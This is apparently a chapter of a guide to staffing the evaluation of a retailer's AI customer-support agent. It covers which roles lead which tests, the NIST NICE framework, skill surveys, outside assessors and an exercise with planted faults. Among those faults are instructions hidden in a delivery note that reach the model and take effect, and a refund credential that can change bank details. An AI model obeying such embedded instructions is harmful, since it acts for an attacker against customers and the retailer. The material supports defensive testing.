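The retailer's evaluation requires knowledge of access control, privacy law, statistics, hacking and the refund policy. Hardly anyone knows all five well, but for each subject, most organisations above a certain size employ someone who knows it. The table assigns each evaluation task to the role that needs to learn the least to do it.

| Evaluation task | Who leads it | What they already know | What they need to add |
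|---|---|---|---|
| Checking permissions and revocation | Identity engineer | Accounts, tokens, scopes, access logs | How a scaffold attaches credentials to tool calls; how to combine an agent's rights with those of the person it acts for |
| Tracing data | Data protection lead | Retention rules, supplier contracts, privacy law | What enters the model's context and memory; how links and tool parameters carry data out |
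| Measuring reliability | Statistician or data scientist | Sampling, confidence intervals | Reading traces; how to treat repeated runs of the same case |
| Analysing failures and injecting faults | Application security tester | Isolated test systems, reproducing bugs | Telling a model's error from a scaffold's; testing software that varies from run to run |
| Testing prompt injection | Application security tester | Common attacks, how attackers adapt | Writing persuasive text instead of code; fitting an attack to one model |
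| Judging benchmarks and building a private test set | Statistician or data scientist | Biased samples, measurement error | Scaffolds, leaked answers, automated judges that make mistakes |
| Retesting after changes | Statistician or data scientist | Comparing two groups | Which changes make which results out of date |
| Deciding on deployment | Business owner | The refund policy, the cost of mistakes, staff workload | Reading an uncertainty range; what the agent can still do when it misbehaves |

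One person can fill more than one of the five roles. An identity engineer might also do the application testing, for example. But whoever adjusts the agent's instructions shouldn't keep the held-back test cases. The business owner shouldn't grade the results either, because someone who wants the agent in use by a deadline has a reason to be lenient.

The business owner's staff do more of the work than the table suggests. Writing the retailer's 320 test cases takes about 107 hours if two employees each spend ten minutes on every case. Regrading the replies takes nine hours, and having two people attack the agent for three days takes 48. About 70% of these 164 hours require someone who knows the refund policy, and only the rest require a security specialist.

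Some faults are easy to miss because no single role is set up to catch them. For example, if the agent issues a correct refund but skips the ownership check, the data scientist's software records a success and the identity engineer sees a permitted call, so nobody reports it. A quick remedy is for the whole group to read about ten traces together before anyone writes up results.

### The NICE framework's AI Security area

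NIST maintains the NICE framework, an official US catalogue of cybersecurity skills. It groups statements of knowledge and skill into competency areas, which employers and colleges can use to plan jobs and courses. The AI Security area had only a title and a description until 3 December 2025, when *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* added 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements. NIST wrote 38 of these for the new version and took the other 52 from elsewhere in the framework. By NIST's reckoning, more than half of what people need to know about AI security is general cybersecurity knowledge.

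NIST also rewrote the description, making it less useful for evaluators. The earlier text, which CISA has published on its careers site, was about securing AI against attacks and ensuring that it is "adequately contained". The new text is about understanding AI systems and using them securely. An employee who never pastes customer data into a chatbot fits the new description well but may not know how to test an agent's refund limit.

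Two skills from the draft NIST released in 2025, in *Proposed NICE Framework Updates for Public Comment*, are relevant to agents. *Impact of AI on Cybersecurity Jobs*, a blog post by the security company Network Intelligence, quotes them as "developing prompts for generative AI systems" and "identifying possible mistakes or hallucinations in AI-generated outputs". The first helps evaluators write injection attacks, and the second helps them grade replies. However, both concern the text a model reads or writes. An evaluator who is excellent at spotting a false statement in an email might still not think to compare a promised refund with the payment records.

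The new description doesn't mention measuring how often a system fails or testing what it may do on another person's behalf. A manager who builds a job description from the AI Security list should check it for these two subjects, repeated-run statistics and delegated authority, and add either one if it is missing. Other competency areas cover some of the remaining skills. One deals with managing access privileges. Another covers cyber resiliency, and CISA lists it as including skill in analysing attack paths, defining loss scenarios and performing fault tree analysis, which works back from a harmful event to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The retailer needs similar skills to work out how the agent could delete every open order.

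In NIST's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce*, Karen Wetzel, who leads work on the framework, called the planned contents of the AI Security area a "broad, basic set" of statements. NIST never presented the area as a complete job, and Wetzel said that it might have to update existing work roles or create new ones.

A later version, NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026), doesn't fill the gap. Released on 28 April, it added statements on cryptography and on building security into software development, but NIST's *Change Logs*, updated in May, list no change to the AI Security area since December. The new version also added a work role for supply-chain risk, and someone in that role would be a good choice to vet an outside company's MCP server.

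### What surveys of skills can and can't show

Security leaders say they are short of people who understand AI. Pentera, which sells security testing tools, surveyed 300 chief information security officers and other senior security leaders in the US. According to an article by a Pentera employee in The Hacker News, 50% named a lack of internal expertise as a main obstacle to securing AI systems, and only 17% named budget. Pentera benefits if customers believe they have the money for testing but need outside help. Still, the finding is plausible, and surveys from other organisations suggest the same.

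O'Reilly, which publishes technical books and courses, surveyed 209 security professionals in September for Loukides's *The State of AI Security* (2026). Help Net Security's *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (2026) reports that 7% said they had no skills gap. Respondents worried most about agents having excessive permissions or no obvious owner.

ISC2, a professional body that sells security certifications, found that 59% of respondents to its 2025 workforce study had critical or significant skills needs on their teams, up from 44% a year earlier. AI was the most common need, at 41%, followed by cloud security at 36%. Identity and access management, which is very important in evaluating an agent, was at 22%. These figures appear in NIST's *Shaping the Future of the Cyber Workforce in the Age of AI* (2026), a set of webinar slides that doesn't give the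 number of respondents.

*AI Use in Cybersecurity Jumped From 50% to 78% in a Year* (2026) reports a survey of 536 practitioners that the training company SANS Institute ran with sponsorship from Google, Microsoft, Wiz and other vendors. In the survey, 73% said AI had changed their team's training requirements, up from 51% in 2025. Some 76% had a role in governing their organisation's AI, but more than half said they had no formal audit framework to support it.

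A skills shortage would help each of these organisations sell its products or services, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent surveys would be.

The bigger difficulty is that none of the surveys tested respondents' skills. Someone who reports a gap may know enough to notice it, while someone who reports none may never have watched an agent fail. The 7% in O'Reilly's survey could be the best evaluators or the worst. Only 11% of the same respondents worried about prompt injection, a share Loukides considers too low. Some of the other 89% may underestimate the attack, and some may have already limited what a successful one could do, but the survey doesn't distinguish between them.

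"AI skills" also covers both using AI to sort alerts and investigate incidents and securing the AI that other departments use. In O'Reilly's survey, respondents most often wanted to get more out of the AI tools they already had. Someone who needs training in that may not need to evaluate agents, so ISC2's 41% doesn't measure a shortage of agent evaluators.

Survey results also depend on the exact question. In Pentera's survey, 67% reported limited visibility into how their organisation uses AI, but 48% named limited visibility as a top obstacle. The usual margin of error, about six points either way for a result of 50% from 300 people, assumes a random sample. *Security & AI Practitioner Survey*, which appears to be the entry form for O'Reilly's survey, has a single screening question, about whether cybersecurity is part of the person's job. People who choose to answer a survey on AI security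 probably think about it more than their colleagues do.

The surveys are decent evidence that many security leaders feel unprepared. The retailer has to test its own staff to find out whether they can evaluate the support agent.

### Should everyone build an agent?

Ahmed AbuGharbia, an instructor at the SANS Institute, thinks security staff should start by building an agent themselves. He compares AI to earlier technologies, saying that nobody can configure a firewall well without understanding networks, and that companies that moved to the cloud without first understanding it bought tools and wrote policies but still had no real control. He also warns that business units will bypass a security team that can't question a design or propose a workable alternative.

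AbuGharbia's article ends by advertising his own course, but its main suggestion, connecting a model to one tool, is a good one and takes only a day. A person who does this will see that the model only writes requests and that the scaffold holds the access key. They will also encounter the default settings. AbuGharbia describes a self-hosted assistant connected to the messaging app Telegram, which could respond to anyone who messages it until its owner pairs it with a single trusted account. Someone who has set up an assistant like this is more likely to check for that problem in a vendor's product.

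However, his firewall comparison supports a narrower conclusion than "everyone should build an agent", because firewall administrators need to understand networks but don't have to build a firewall. Building an agent also doesn't teach sampling, and it could make the builder overconfident, since someone who gets good results in ten out of ten cases may think the agent is finished. At the retailer, the identity engineer and the application security tester should each build a small agent. The data scientist would learn more from a day of reading traces, and the business owner from a day of handling complaints alongside the agent's drafts.

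### A specialist team or outside assessors

A small team that does nothing else could handle evaluation instead. The best argument for this is that skill at attacking agents is unevenly spread. In the Gray Swan contest, a few participants wrote the attacks that worked most widely, and a tester who attacks one agent a year is unlikely to become that good.

Such specialists are hard to hire. The National Security Agency and the National Science Foundation have developed two programmes for American colleges, one on using AI for cybersecurity and one on securing AI. The NIST slides list ten institutions with a validated version of the first and three with one of the second. Even the programme on securing AI, which requires advanced mathematics, deep learning and adversarial learning, makes its unit on model selection and evaluation optional, so employers should ask graduates whether they took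 it.

A central team makes sense for a company with many agents. Evaluating 20 agents a year at 164 hours each would take 3,280 hours, or about two full-time jobs, before any retesting. For a retailer with one agent, a central team would be expensive, and its members would still need customer service to explain the refund policy.

Outside assessors have experience testing other companies' agents and no stake in the project's launch date, but they have a reason to please whoever pays them. They also can't decide how much money the retailer is willing to lose. Their main drawback is that they leave, and if the retailer's agent goes through four model updates and a dozen changes to its instructions in a year, somebody has to decide on and carry out up to 16 retests. The contract should therefore require the assessors to hand over their attacks, test files and written method, and to watch an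 employee successfully repeat one of the tests before they leave.

For the retailer, the most practical arrangement is to keep permissions, data and retesting in-house, borrow a data scientist from another department for a couple of weeks, and pay outside specialists to carry out the attacks that need the most skill. Other organisations also seem to be building on what they have. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of over 300 security professionals, who most often secured AI with general-purpose tools and processes they already had, and least often with products made specifically for AI security. This approach is common, but it may not be the most effective.

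A small organisation can't divide the work like this. A shop with ten employees and one part-time technician should limit the agent to drafting replies, so that there is less to evaluate. The technician can spend an afternoon trying forbidden calls on a test account, and the people who answer the email can write 50 test cases. If none of the 50 produces a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 6%, by the rule of three. That may be tolerable when an employee reads every draft, but it would be reckless to let the agent pay refunds alone on that evidence. A shop that can't afford a few days of outside help should therefore keep the refund tool switched off.

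### Courses and certificates

Courses on testing AI are now easy to find. The SANS Institute, for example, offers a course on penetration testing of AI systems. It also maps its courses and related GIAC certifications to the NICE framework. The mapping helps managers find a course for a particular role, but it doesn't help them find training in subjects the framework leaves out.

A certificate shows that someone passed the provider's exam on a certain date. The date matters because, according to AbuGharbia, published lists of threats change "week to week". The retailer should prefer a course in which students attack a working agent and must explain a trace, and should ask whether it covers repeated runs. Applicants with and without a certificate can take the same practical test.

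### An exercise with planted faults

In this test, staff get an agent with known faults, and the organiser scores them on which ones they find. At the retailer, a colleague who isn't taking the test copies the support agent into the isolated test system and plants eight faults. The organiser writes down how to reproduce each fault and confirms that it occurs.

The organiser also adds two harmless decoys that look suspicious, to penalise anyone who reports everything that looks odd. In one, the agent refuses an angry customer a refund that the policy forbids. In the other, the payment system rejects refunds above $150, although the documented limit is $200.

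An identity engineer, an application security tester and a data scientist each work alone for six hours. They get the same credentials, refund policy, traces and vendor's test report. A participant earns two points for reproducing a fault and naming a control that would stop it, one for describing it without proof, and none for missing it. For a fault in the test report, the proof is a corrected calculation or the record that gives the answer away. The results might look like this:

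| Planted fault | Identity engineer | Security tester | Data scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The refund credential can change bank details | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B. A Denver employee can get Boston orders through the agent | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C. One customer's notes appear in another's case | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| D. Error logs keep full card numbers | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E. A timeout leads to a second refund | 0 | 2 | 1 |
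| F. Instructions hidden in a delivery note reach the model and work | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| G. The report counts 40 cases run five times as 200 cases | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| H. The test records already contain the correct refund | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total out of 16 | 4 | 9 | 6 |

The best team member proved four of the eight faults, and the three together proved seven. Without the security tester, the other two would have proved only four and missed the hidden instructions. The retailer should train a second person to do the security tester's work or arrange for an outsider to cover it.

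Fault B shows why the scoring requires proof. The security tester logged in to the chat window as the Denver employee and asked for a Boston order. The model declined, and the tester wrote "access correctly restricted". The identity engineer sent the same request directly to the order system, using the agent's credential and the Denver employee's identity, and received the order. The restriction existed only in the agent's instructions. The tester could have made the same call but didn't know it was necessary. Half an hour with the identity engineer would probably be enough to teach them this.

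Nobody proved fault D. The tester suspected that the logs held card numbers but never searched them. The data protection lead hadn't taken part, so the next exercise should include her. The tester also wrongly reported the $150 limit as a serious fault. One false alarm in six hours isn't a big problem, but developers will soon ignore a team that raises ten for every real fault.

A total score would be a poor pass mark, because a participant could make up for missing a disclosure of customer data by finding an error in the vendor's arithmetic. It would be better to require the team to prove faults A, B, C and F, which could cause the most harm, and to have at least two people who can find each one. This team proved all four, but A is the only one that two people proved, so the team doesn't meet the second requirement.

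Eight faults are too few to measure ability precisely. A team that finds seven of eight could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 53% to 98%, and that range applies only to faults like the planted ones. The organiser can't plant a kind of fault that nobody has thought of, so a poor result is more informative than a good one.

A related method gives a rough idea of how many faults remain in the real agent. Suppose two people examine it separately. The first finds ten faults, the second finds eight, and five are on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's faults, so perhaps they found half of all the faults, which would put the total at 16:

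estimated total = (10 × 8) / 5 = 16

Between them they have found 13, so about three may be left. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from repeated captures.

The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent and that all faults are equally easy to find. It is too low when two people have the same training, because they tend to miss the same faults, and too high when their skills are very different, because they find few faults in common. In the exercise, the security tester proved four faults and the identity engineer two, with one in common, so the formula gives the correct total of eight. But the tester and the data scientist proved none in common, so for them the formula gives no answer. With numbers this small, getting a correct estimate depends a good deal on luck.

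Staff will remember the faults, so each exercise needs new ones. The best source is the retailer's own record of problems that reached customers after an evaluation had missed them.
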